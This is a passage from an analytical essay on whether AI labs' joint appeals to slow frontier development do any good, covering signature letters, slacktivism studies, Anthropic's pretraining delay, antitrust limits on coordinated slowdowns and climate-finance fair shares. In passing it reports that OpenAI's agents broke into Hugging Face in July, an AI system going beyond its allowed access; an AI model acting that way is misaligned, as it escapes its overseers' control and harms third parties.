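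The July letter did less than that, because it made the worry about speed common knowledge among staff at competing labs but didn't create common knowledge that any lab would slow. Nate Soares also thought its phrase "address emerging risks" was "doing double duty". Readers could take it to mean models that break out of test environments, while signatories could mean machines that replace humanity. thezvi agreed that the phrase was ambiguous on purpose. The ambiguity may have won signatures, but it also meant that signatories could learn less from them about one another's worries.

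In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran studied the effects of *preference falsification*, his term for people misrepresenting what they want because of social pressure. Unlike the students in the smoke-filled room, these people know what they think and keep it to themselves.

Kuran argued that each person has a threshold of visible support at which they will speak up. Suppose ten engineers all privately want a slowdown. The first will sign a letter alone, the second once one other person has signed, the third once two have, and so on, so all ten sign. If the second engineer instead needed two others to sign first, only the first would sign. The ten hold the same opinions in both cases, but an outsider counting signatures would think the second group almost unanimously content. Kuran used this reasoning to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised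 nearly everyone, including many who took part.

Reactions to the July letter suggest that it gave people new information. thezvi took it as strong evidence that support for caution was greater than people had thought. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo became noticeably more optimistic that the world would choose wisely, mostly because of the letter. Neel Nanda, a signatory at Google DeepMind, was glad to see a consensus across labs. Another commenter, who sometimes talks to policymakers, found such letters useful because officials who know they lack expertise can cite them as cover for acting. None of this required anyone to stop work, which counts in favour of appeals. It counts for less with each repetition, because another letter adds very little once everybody knows that everybody is worried.

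### Who should set the pace?

Slowing AI could delay treatments people need, and speeding it up could endanger people who never asked for it. A company seems to have no right to make that choice for everyone. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, wanted democratic processes, rather than individual labs, to set the pace of progress. On this argument from legitimacy, a lab that asks government to act is declining a power it shouldn't have.

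The argument is strongest against a private deal in which a few chief executives set the speed of a technology for the whole world, and much weaker against a lab that slows itself. Companies often delay or cancel their own products, and nobody thinks they need a vote first. A lab that races also affects the pace for everyone else, and it has no better mandate to do so than a lab that slows. Trump and Johnson declined to impose a slowdown, but they didn't forbid one.

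Wolfe added that the public and policymakers can't decide anything democratically without information about frontier training, the use of models inside the labs, and their risks and safeguards. The labs hold most of this information and could publish much of it without waiting for a law. A lab that leaves the decision to the public therefore takes on a duty to inform the public.

Karpf, who has spent years analyzing the manifestos of technology executives, used the same premise to criticize Amodei's own plan. Amodei had compared his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf pointed out that banks accept those supervisors because the government requires them to, under threat of enormous fines.

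Karpf also asked who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic was advertising entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If the industry's own funders matched that salary, the evaluators would depend on the people they were checking. If the evaluators earned a fifth as much as the lab staff they worked beside, they would eventually apply for jobs at the lab. He compared them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed. This is a good objection to voluntary evaluators, but it is weaker when a public body pays the evaluators and can send them back after a lab throws them out.

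Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, reached a similar view by considering competition. Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety*, which he co-wrote in 2024, warned that without common standards some companies would cut corners and leave society to deal with the consequences. Wheeler proposed an enforceable agreement that applies the same safety standards to everyone. *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (Wheeler, 2026) returned to the need for labs to make decisions in the public interest. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026), written after the White House accord, objected that the accord let the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

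Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thought Trump foolish to reject regulation but didn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution. Amodei's November request for a binding law partly answers these critics, since a law would apply to Anthropic even if the company stopped supporting it, but it doesn't address their worry about who writes the law. Some action also doesn't have to wait for a new law. Karpf cited Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argued that the agency could already be much more aggressive with AI companies.

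### Does signing use up the will to act?

All these defences depend on signers still doing whatever else they would have done without the appeal. If signing makes people feel they have done their part, even a justified appeal could leave the danger greater than if they had stayed silent.

Kirk Kristofferson, Katherine White and John Peloza published the best-known experiments on this in *The Nature of Slacktivism* (2014). *Slacktivism* is token support that takes little effort and achieves little. In some of their studies, people received a pin for a cause and either wore it where others could see it or took it away in an envelope. Those who had shown their support publicly went on to help less than those who had shown it privately. However, Moussaoui, Blondé and colleagues point out in *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?* (2022) that in two of the studies,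 token supporters did not differ significantly from people who had made no gesture. The gap between public and private support is therefore poor evidence that signing is worse than doing nothing.

Moussaoui and colleagues tested whether the motive matters. In their first experiment, 184 people on a Swiss campus read either a story about helping an elderly person, meant to put them in a helpful frame of mind, or one about trying to impress a job interviewer. The researchers then offered half of them a badge supporting blood donation, and asked everyone to volunteer a few hours for a donation campaign. The badge roughly quadrupled the odds of volunteering among people who had read the helping story, but made no clear difference among those who had read about the interview. A week later, 68% of those who had accepted a badge said they hadn't worn it.

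Another of their experiments gave evidence of the opposite. People wrote a slogan for blood donation, and a week later reported whether they had tried to give blood. After the interview story, writing a slogan cut the odds that people reported trying by about 90%, though the margin of error ranged from almost no reduction to a nearly complete one. After the helping story, writing a slogan had no clear effect.

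When the researchers combined their three experiments, a token act raised later support by about a third of a standard deviation among people primed to help, and lowered it by about a quarter among people primed to impress. Neither result was clearly different from zero. The stories had also shifted people's motives only slightly in a pilot study. The pattern is plausible, but far too uncertain to predict what a particular signatory will do next.

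Research on related effects also gives the pessimists little support. Moussaoui and colleagues describe three large attempts to replicate *moral licensing*, the idea that a good deed makes people feel entitled to behave worse afterwards. Pooled with the original studies, these attempts showed no significant effect. *Counter-Discourse Activism on Social Media* summarises a review by Henrik Christensen, which found that people who take part in politics online are slightly more likely to take part offline as well. Politically keen people probably do more of both, so the correlation doesn't show that one leads to the other.

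Another risk of announcing a plan is that people may work less on it once others acknowledge it. In *When Intentions Go Public* (2009), Peter Gollwitzer and colleagues had law students write down intentions to make the most of their studies. When an experimenter read and acknowledged the intentions, students who cared about becoming lawyers later spent less time working on legal cases. The acknowledgment seems to have made them feel closer to being lawyers. A lab that wants to be known as the careful one could likewise feel closer to that goal when people praise its essay.

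But the result may depend on the audience. In *When Goals Are Known* (2020), Howard Klein and colleagues found that people were more committed to a goal, and performed better, after telling it to someone they considered higher in status. This finding counts against a general rule that announcing a goal weakens it, though it doesn't overturn Gollwitzer's result, because the experiment was different.

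Specific pledges have a better record. Anne Marike Lokhorst and colleagues (2013) combined experiments and found that people who committed themselves to actions such as recycling or saving energy changed their behaviour more than people who had made no commitment. A meta-analysis by Benjamin Harkin and colleagues (2016) found that tracking progress towards goals helped more when people reported the results or made them public. People know each week whether they have kept a promise to recycle, but they can't really break a signed statement that AI should go well. The evidence is therefore most encouraging for appeals that include a checkable promise by the signer, such as Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators.

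### Advocates who don't take their own advice

Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber (2016) asked people to read about a climate researcher who gave advice on saving energy. When the researcher had a large carbon footprint, readers found them less credible and were less inclined to follow the advice. In a 2019 follow-up, the three also found less support for public policies when their advocate had a large footprint. Much of the damage disappeared if the advocate had since cut their emissions.

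The Sunday driver's trip may have no effect on the climate, but neighbours who hear about it may stop listening to the driver's case for a new law. The duty to campaign then restores much of the duty to stay at home. Sinnott-Armstrong doubted that one person influences enough people for this to matter, and Freiman notes that the driver could avoid notice by going out late at night. Neither reply works for a frontier lab, because its model releases are international news.

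Karpf reacted to Amodei much as those readers reacted to the climate researcher. He believed that Amodei was worried, but observed that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Hypocrisy makes a warning less persuasive, though neither hypocrisy nor self-interest makes it false. An appeal is useless unless it persuades people, so labs that want a law have a reason to restrain themselves first, even if their restraint barely reduces the danger directly.

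### From students to companies

Nearly all the people in these experiments were making low-stakes decisions on their own behalf. Slacktivism is supposed to work by satisfying a person's wish to feel good about themselves. A company has no such wish, but its chief executive and staff do, so the research is more relevant to how hard they push after signing than to what the company's budget allows.

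A company's statement can also last longer than a student's badge, because employees can quote it back to the board years later. But companies that signed the Business Roundtable's statement broke the law no less often afterwards. That evidence should count for more here than evidence about badges, because it comes from actual corporate signatories.

The AI labs can't yet provide a fair test. Anthropic took more steps of its own after its June post, including delaying its next training run, but the Hugging Face break-in came in between and could easily explain the change. Comparing signers with non-signers wouldn't settle it either. thezvi noticed that Musk's company was the one conspicuous absence among the employers of the July signatories, but its attitude to safety differed from Anthropic's long before the letter.

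## What an AI lab can do alone and what needs an agreement

Within a day or so of Amodei's September essay, David Sacks told the labs that they didn't need anybody's permission to slow down. Sacks chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers and was the White House's AI czar until March. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, so they can slow down if they think it is moving too fast. "The easiest way not to build superintelligence", he wrote, was for them "to agree not to build it".

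*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks rejected the waiver from competition law and the government approval process that the labs wanted along with a slowdown. He thinks product liability, which makes companies pay for harm caused by their defective products, already gives labs a reason to be careful. But liability works less well as the possible harm grows. A lab worth $1 trillion that does $10 trillion of damage can pay for only a tenth of it, so its shareholders have little reason to worry about the rest.

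The labs answer that a lab that slows down alone will be overtaken. Lawfare, a website about law and national security, quotes Anthropic's warning that a slowdown in which "the least cautious actors catch up" could leave everyone less safe.

Sacks and the labs can both be right, but about different lengths of time. Suppose the leading lab is 12 weeks ahead of its nearest rival. If it stops all its work for 6 weeks, the world's first dangerous system arrives 6 weeks later, and the lab still leads. If it stops for 30 weeks, that system arrives only 12 weeks later, because the rival builds it. A leader acting alone can therefore postpone the danger by its delay or its lead, whichever is shorter. A lab in second place can't postpone it, though slowing down would reduce some of the pressure on the leader.

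The steps a lab takes alone are also evidence of why it appeals to others. If it skips steps that would barely set it back, that suggests diffusion of responsibility, because competition explains only a refusal to take steps that would put it at a disadvantage. A lab that mainly wants a good reputation will choose visible steps that demand little of it, while one that accepts a duty of its own will do what it can without waiting for others to respond.

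### What the labs have done alone

Anthropic has done the most. It delayed *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, because it decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it could then provide. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation. The delay runs from November to January and lasts at least six weeks. Anthropic wants the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

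Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after training a model that "advances the frontier", during which it will not use the model in research meant to make later models more capable. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures can keep up. Anthropic's embedded evaluators have also started work.

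OpenAI paused some of its training in July, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Most companies would stop some work after an accident like that, so we can't infer much from the pause about how OpenAI behaves when nothing has gone wrong. But OpenAI was still one of the three leading labs in November, which shows that a lab can interrupt some training and remain competitive.

Outsiders can't yet tell how much Anthropic's delay changed. Archimedes, a reader of StanislavKrym's post, wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Another reader replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, somebody would expose it. Somebody probably would expose an outright lie, but that is less likely if the timing was merely convenient. Embedded evaluators could settle the question by comparing the new schedule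 with the old one.

Anthropic could also afford to wait. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company had gone public on 19 November, raising $81 billion in the largest public offering on record. A smaller lab with less cash might find a six-week delay much harder. But the labs that set the pace of AI development also have the most money, so few of them could cite a lack of it as a reason not to delay.

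### What a six-week delay achieves

Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) explains the estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

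The estimate comes from the project's model of how AI research speeds up as AI systems do more of it. Anthropic has delayed one training run, but its staff and existing models can keep running experiments and finding better ways to train during those six weeks. The new run can use what they find, so only about 6% of the delay remains when dangerous capabilities arrive.

By the same method, the 14-day wait has a larger effect. If a lab observed the wait throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, the full automation of AI research would come a median of about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The wait applies to every new model, and it slows the loop in which each model helps to build the next. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by about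 three and a half to five months.

These are medians from wide ranges. The figures for the longer wait also assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. He thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low. The project itself wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, while Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable".

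The estimate measures only time. If Anthropic spends the six weeks protecting its weights and this prevents a theft, the benefit could be much greater than a few days. The estimate also weakens the claim that a lab which slows down alone gets overtaken, because a delay that barely slows Anthropic's progress towards dangerous capabilities barely helps a rival to get there first. Anthropic may lose six weeks of sales from its next model, but that commercial loss is a much weaker reason for refusing to wait than the risk of being overtaken.

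A company interested only in its reputation would announce the delay and skip the 14-day wait, which gets less press coverage and probably slows research more. Anthropic adopted both, which is some evidence against the purely strategic explanation. But 14 days is much shorter than a lead of a few months, so competition could explain why the wait isn't longer.

### The "Race to the Top"

A lab that acts alone can also influence its rivals. Amodei uses the term "Race to the Top" for showing that responsible practices are possible and using market-like forces to make other companies adopt them. He says it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

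Amodei's main example is recruitment. Many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect. If he is right, a safety measure is less of a burden to a lab than it seems, because it attracts staff whom rivals also want.

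Amodei doesn't name the practices or the companies, so outsiders can't check the claim directly. The history of safety frameworks gives it some support. In these documents, labs say what dangerous abilities they will test for and what safeguards they will then apply. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. But the British government had asked leading companies to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so OpenAI and DeepMind may have been responding to that request as much as to Anthropic.

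Embedded evaluators are a clearer case. Altman promised to match Anthropic's the same day Amodei announced them, and less than three weeks later the White House accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic pushes rivals to improve their safety practices but also, by building more capable models, to race towards superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate, so he thinks the safety gains don't justify the race. He also suspects that some applicants praise a safety practice because they think it will get them hired, which would lead other companies to overestimate how much recruits care about it.

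Amodei admits that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. But he adds in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent from behind. That makes it a weaker reason for staying ahead, because a lab that slipped to second place could still hire people who admired its restraint.

### "If we don't, someone else will"

A lab's fear of being overtaken often turns into the replacement excuse. Economists have tested how people behave when they can use it.

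In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech let people choose between €10 and saving the life of a healthy laboratory mouse. When people decided alone, 46% took the money. Other participants were sellers who each had a mouse in their care and could bargain with a buyer over how to split €20. They knew that the mouse would die if they made a deal, and 72% of them were willing to accept €10 or less. In a larger market with nine sellers and seven buyers, 76% of sellers were willing to do so.

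This experiment is weak evidence for the replacement excuse, though people often cite it. Most of the increase had already appeared when a seller had only one buyer and nobody could replace that seller, since refusing was certain to save the mouse. Adding competitors raised the figure by only four percentage points. In a later study, Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir (2023) attributed the decline in moral behaviour to repeating the decision rather than to trading.

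*Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020), by Falk, Szech and Thomas Neuber, tests the excuse more directly. In the experiment, people were in groups of eight, with eight mice at stake. Everyone decided at the same time, and all the mice died if even one person chose the money. Significantly more people chose the money than when each decided alone about one mouse. People's beliefs about their chance of being pivotal were a main reason for the difference. The effect also appeared when the victim was a charity, and it grew when people repeated the experiment.

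The people in these groups had good reason to think they weren't pivotal. If each of the other seven had a 46% chance of taking the money, as in the first experiment, all seven would refuse only about 1% of the time, so one person's refusal would save no mice about 99% of the time. The excuse was correct for almost everyone who used it, but the mice died because so many people acted on it.

The experiment's rule that one person is enough to cause the harm resembles weakest-link problems in AI safety, but the timing differs. In the experiment, refusing the money didn't delay the mice's deaths if somebody else took it. A lab with a lead can delay the danger by holding back, even if it can't prevent it.

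In *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, Bartling and Özdemir found that people did not use the excuse when a social norm clearly condemned the selfish action. Without such a norm, people were more likely to act selfishly if somebody else could do so in their place. If this applies to companies, the excuse should have little force for a lab tempted to sell instructions for making a biological weapon, which nearly everyone would condemn. It should have much more force in decisions about the speed of training, where people still disagree about what is too fast. Appeals could then do some good by helping to create a norm, even if nobody acts on them immediately.

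Labs also claim that whoever replaced them would be worse. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and work faster. Williams objected that utilitarianism too readily concludes that George should accept, because it makes him as responsible for what someone else would do as for what he does himself, and ignores what acting against his deepest commitments would mean for him. Anthropic's founders faced a similar choice and decided to develop AI.

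RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, put illustrative numbers on this claim. Suppose a lab thinks the chance of things going well is 80% if it builds the most powerful systems, but only 60% if a rival does. If the lab has an even chance of building them first, the overall chance is 70% if it continues, compared with 60% if it stops permanently.

The same numbers can support a short delay. Suppose that six weeks of extra safety work raise the lab's own figure from 80% to 82% but reduce its chance of coming first from 50% to 48%. The world's overall chance rises to 70.6%. The delay would be worthwhile as long as it reduced the lab's chance of coming first by less than about four and a half percentage points. Even a lab that really is the most careful can therefore use this argument against quitting, but not against every delay.

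### Promises that depend on rivals

All three leading labs have written some version of the replacement excuse into their safety frameworks:

- Anthropic added a footnote in October 2024. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, since its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.
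- Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.
- OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

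The three clauses appeared within about six months, faster than the frameworks had spread. Each lab may have thought of the idea separately, but if the frameworks are evidence of a race to the top, these clauses are equally good evidence that labs copy one another's exceptions.

OpenAI's clause is the most careful because it requires the company to tell the public. DeepMind's is the loosest because it doesn't specify how many organisations must fall short, or by how much. None of the clauses is unreasonable in itself, since a safeguard that stops one company from selling a dangerous service does little good if another company sells the same service. But if every lab may relax its safeguards when another does, one careless company could lower the standard for all of them.

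Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, adopted in February 2026, calls for the company to delay development if the risk of catastrophe is significant and it is ahead of its rivals. The delay would last until Anthropic has a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a lead. This is close to what a leading lab can achieve alone. The policy also drops Anthropic's earlier promise to stop regardless of what its rivals do.

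These clauses all describe when a lab may do less. Labs more rarely promise to do more if others do. OpenAI made such a promise in its 2018 charter, committing to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first. The charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger and left the details to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI has continued to compete with Anthropic, which claims to be such a project.

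No chief executive seems to have made a checkable promise to stop if the others stop. Hassabis came fairly close at Davos in January 2026, when he said he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too. Anthropic had said in June only that it "expected" to join a pause. Amodei wrote in November that if Anthropic ever came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, "we would stop". That promise is stronger in one way, because it doesn't depend on rivals, but only Anthropic can say when its condition has been met.

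### When agreeing to slow down may be illegal

Two labs that agree to slow down face a legal problem that a lab slowing down alone doesn't. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, without considering their benefits. They judge most others under the *rule of reason*, which weighs an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits to competition. An agreement to improve products more slowly resembles a limit on output, so courts could condemn it without weighing its benefits.

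Safety is a poor defence for an agreement that restricts competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their society's ban on competitive bidding by arguing that bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it rested on the claim that competition itself was harmful. AI labs that defended an agreement on safety grounds would be making much the same argument.

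The courts have reason to be suspicious of cooperation between competitors. American car makers presented their joint research programme as a way of solving a public problem, but in 1969 the Justice Department accused them of using it to delay the introduction of pollution controls, and the companies settled.

This makes Sacks's advice harder to follow than it sounds. He told the labs to "agree" not to build superintelligence while accusing them of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". A lab can refrain from building superintelligence without antitrust risk only if it makes that decision alone.

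*OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Amodei asked the government in September to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety. In his essay, he suggested a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies approached Congress and regulators about a broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Letting companies set the pace of a whole industry could remove much of its competition, whereas conversations about a dangerous flaw would have little effect on it.

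Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption together. He thought the regulations would protect the leading companies from new competitors, while the exemption would let those companies stop competing with one another. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, Reuters).

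Ferguson has a point about asking for both a law and an exemption. If Congress set a speed limit, each lab would have to obey it, and the labs would not need to agree on one. An exemption is most useful if Congress does nothing, so a company that wants both could reasonably ask for an exemption that ends when a law takes effect.

The administration also disagrees with the labs about whether their rivalry is a problem. In March, Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said the country was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs" whose models overtook one another every week, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). In their appeals, the labs say this same competition is why they can't slow down.

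### The consumers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, alleging that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products (*Buist v. Anthropic PBC*). The plaintiffs want triple damages and a court order ending the alleged agreement. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) identifies the possible victims as paying subscribers.

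The complaint, which uses no leaked documents or secret witnesses, alleges that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. It treats Amodei's essay as the offer and the favourable response to it as the acceptance. Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that cooperation between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier. The consumers argue that the companies showed they knew the risk by asking for a waiver, and showed intent by going ahead without one.

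None of this proves an illegal agreement. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that competitors' parallel behaviour isn't enough without facts that suggest an agreement. Altman's promise to host evaluators doesn't limit what OpenAI can build. Agreeing that the industry should slow down is also different from agreeing to slow down. A class action filed in September would normally still be in its opening stages in December, so the labs are unlikely to learn soon how a court views the claims.

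The lawsuit could still discourage a lab from saying that it will slow down if its rivals do, which is the statement that would help most in an assurance game. That statement looks to a lawyer like an offer to restrain trade, and a rival's reply of "we will too" looks like acceptance, so a vague appeal is legally much safer.

Asking the government for help is safer still. Under the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, which comes from two Supreme Court cases of the 1960s, competitors who jointly ask for a law are generally immune from antitrust claims over the request, even if the law would hurt their rivals. Labs can therefore jointly ask Congress to slow them all down, but they risk an antitrust lawsuit if they agree among themselves to slow down. Some of their appeals to government therefore have a legal explanation and need not reflect cowardice or cunning.

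### Legal routes that are already open

Lawyers disagree about how much joint safety work antitrust law prevents. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues that labs have more room for such work than the debate about a waiver suggests, and describes several existing routes. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, already cooperate to a limited extent through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as Just Security notes.

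A company can ask the Justice Department for a *business review letter*, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. Just Security warns that these often take months, which is too slow for urgent work. But ProMarket, a publication about competition policy, notes that the department quickly approved cooperation between medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic. The speed seems to depend mostly on how urgent officials consider the problem. A letter makes government action much less likely but doesn't rule it out, and it doesn't stop consumers from suing.

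Another law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, gives more protection against lawsuits. Competitors who notify the government of a joint research venture are judged under the rule of reason and face ordinary damages instead of triple damages. Just Security argues that this will rarely help AI labs, because their safety work moves too fast for formal contracts. The Defense Production Act is a stronger option. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it for medical supplies in 2020. Labs could use it without a new law, but only if the president wanted the agreement.

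Clearer guidance would be easier to provide. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, which left companies to work out the law for themselves, according to the American Action Forum. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reported that the agencies asked on 23 February 2026 for views on a replacement. Lawfare suggests that the agencies could use new guidance to promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

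Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November also preferred guidance to an exemption (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). One proposed a standard-setting organisation, and another warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. A third doubted that agencies or courts could weigh safety against lost competition at all, given the engineers' case. This last objection matters most for a joint slowdown, because safety is its only justification. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption a ruse, but they too propose a way to structure safety talks.

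The measures that labs have taken or discussed therefore need different amounts of help:

| Measure | What it needs | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying its own training or releases | One lab | Postpones danger by no more than the lab's lead |
| Waiting before using a new model for research | One lab | Outsiders can't check it without evaluators |
| Hosting evaluators and publishing safety methods | One lab | Evaluators can vouch only for that lab |
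| Sharing test methods and warnings about flaws | A lawful agreement | Companies lack clear guidance |
| Limiting training speed or release dates together | An agreement with government protection, or a law | Consumers or regulators may sue without it |
| Inspecting and penalising a lab that refuses to slow | A government | Its power mostly ends at the border |
| Slowing labs in rival countries | Several governments | They need a way to check compliance |

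Sacks is right about the first three rows, and the labs are right that those steps alone wouldn't slow the whole industry. A lab that wants its rivals to follow can still announce a fixed-length delay and publish what it learns, without asking for anything in return. Competition law places few limits on a company slowing its own work, and if a rival then independently decides to do the same, neither has promised the other anything.

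## Climate pledges: what happens when no one's share is named

AI labs have been making joint appeals for only a few years, so there is little record of what follows from them. Governments have been making joint promises about climate change since 1992, and some of those promises have already come due. Promises of money are the easiest to check, because anyone can compare the dollars promised with those paid.

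At the Copenhagen climate summit in 2009, developed countries committed to "mobilizing jointly USD 100 billion dollars a year by 2020" to help developing countries cut their emissions and cope with a warmer climate. The word "jointly" left each country's share undefined. *A fair share of climate finance?* (Colenbrander, Cao and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that the climate agreements contain no formula for dividing the sum, and that no government had publicly stated what it thought it owed. The promise also left open which countries counted as developed and how much of the money could come from private investors. Negotiators accepted this loose wording as a political compromise.

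The rich countries missed the $100 billion goal in 2020 and 2021. They first met it in 2022, when climate finance rose by $26.3 billion to $115.9 billion, according to the OECD's *Developed countries materially surpassed their USD 100 billion climate finance commitment* (2024). The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tracks the goal at the donors' request. Its *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026) reports that the rich countries met it again in 2023 and 2024. So a promise without named shares can still bring in the money, though here it came two years late.

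### Working out who owed what

Colenbrander and her colleagues at ODI, a think tank in London, tried to calculate the missing shares. They worked out each country's percentage of the developed countries' combined national income, population and carbon dioxide emissions since 1990, then averaged the three. They counted emissions from 1990 because the first major UN scientific assessment of climate change came out that year, so governments could no longer plead ignorance. In 2020, the United States had 45.0% of the income, 34.7% of the population and 50.6% of the emissions. These average 43.4%, so its share of the $100 billion was about $43.4 billion.

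Pettinotti, Colenbrander and colleagues (2025), in *A fair share of climate finance?*, repeated the exercise for 2023:

| Country | Calculated share | Public finance provided in 2023 | Proportion of share provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | $44.73 billion | $18.41 billion | 41% |
| **Japan** | $10.60 billion | $22.26 billion | 210% |
| **Germany** | $8.22 billion | $14.37 billion | 175% |

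A country can dispute the formula used to set its share, but the choice of formula barely matters for the United States, Japan and Germany. Based on population alone, the United States would still have owed about $35 billion, nearly twice what it provided. Japan and Germany provided enough on any of the three measures. The formula matters more for the United Kingdom, which provided $6.06 billion, slightly more than its calculated share but about $1 billion less than it would have owed based on population alone.

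The definition of payment matters more. Pettinotti and colleagues count loans at face value, which makes Japan and France look more generous than they are, because they provide much of their climate finance as loans and can expect to get a lot of that money back.

Japan, Germany and France together provided about $24.5 billion more than their shares, while the United States fell $26.3 billion short. Three medium-sized payers nearly made up for the largest one, whereas Olson expected the largest member of a group to carry the smaller ones. The collective total alone would not have shown that the world's largest economy had provided less than half of its share.

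It is harder to say whether naming the shares in 2009 would have brought the money in on time. ODI's *A fair share of climate finance?*, a later report in the series, attributes the missed deadline largely to the pledge's failure to make individual countries accountable. The 2022 report of the same title, by Colenbrander, Pettinotti and Cao, is more cautious, calling unclear responsibilities one factor. The cautious claim is easier to defend. By a narrower count than the one in the table, the United States provided just 5% of its share in 2020, when its president was taking it out of the Paris climate agreement. A figure in the Copenhagen text is unlikely to have changed his decision.

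Naming shares might have more effect on governments that accept the goal but hope nobody will notice what they pay. Fifteen of the 23 countries in ODI's league table provided their full share in 2023, the most so far. We would expect this if publishing the figures had embarrassed some of them. But most of the countries still falling short had also increased their contributions since 2022, so the table may explain little of the improvement.

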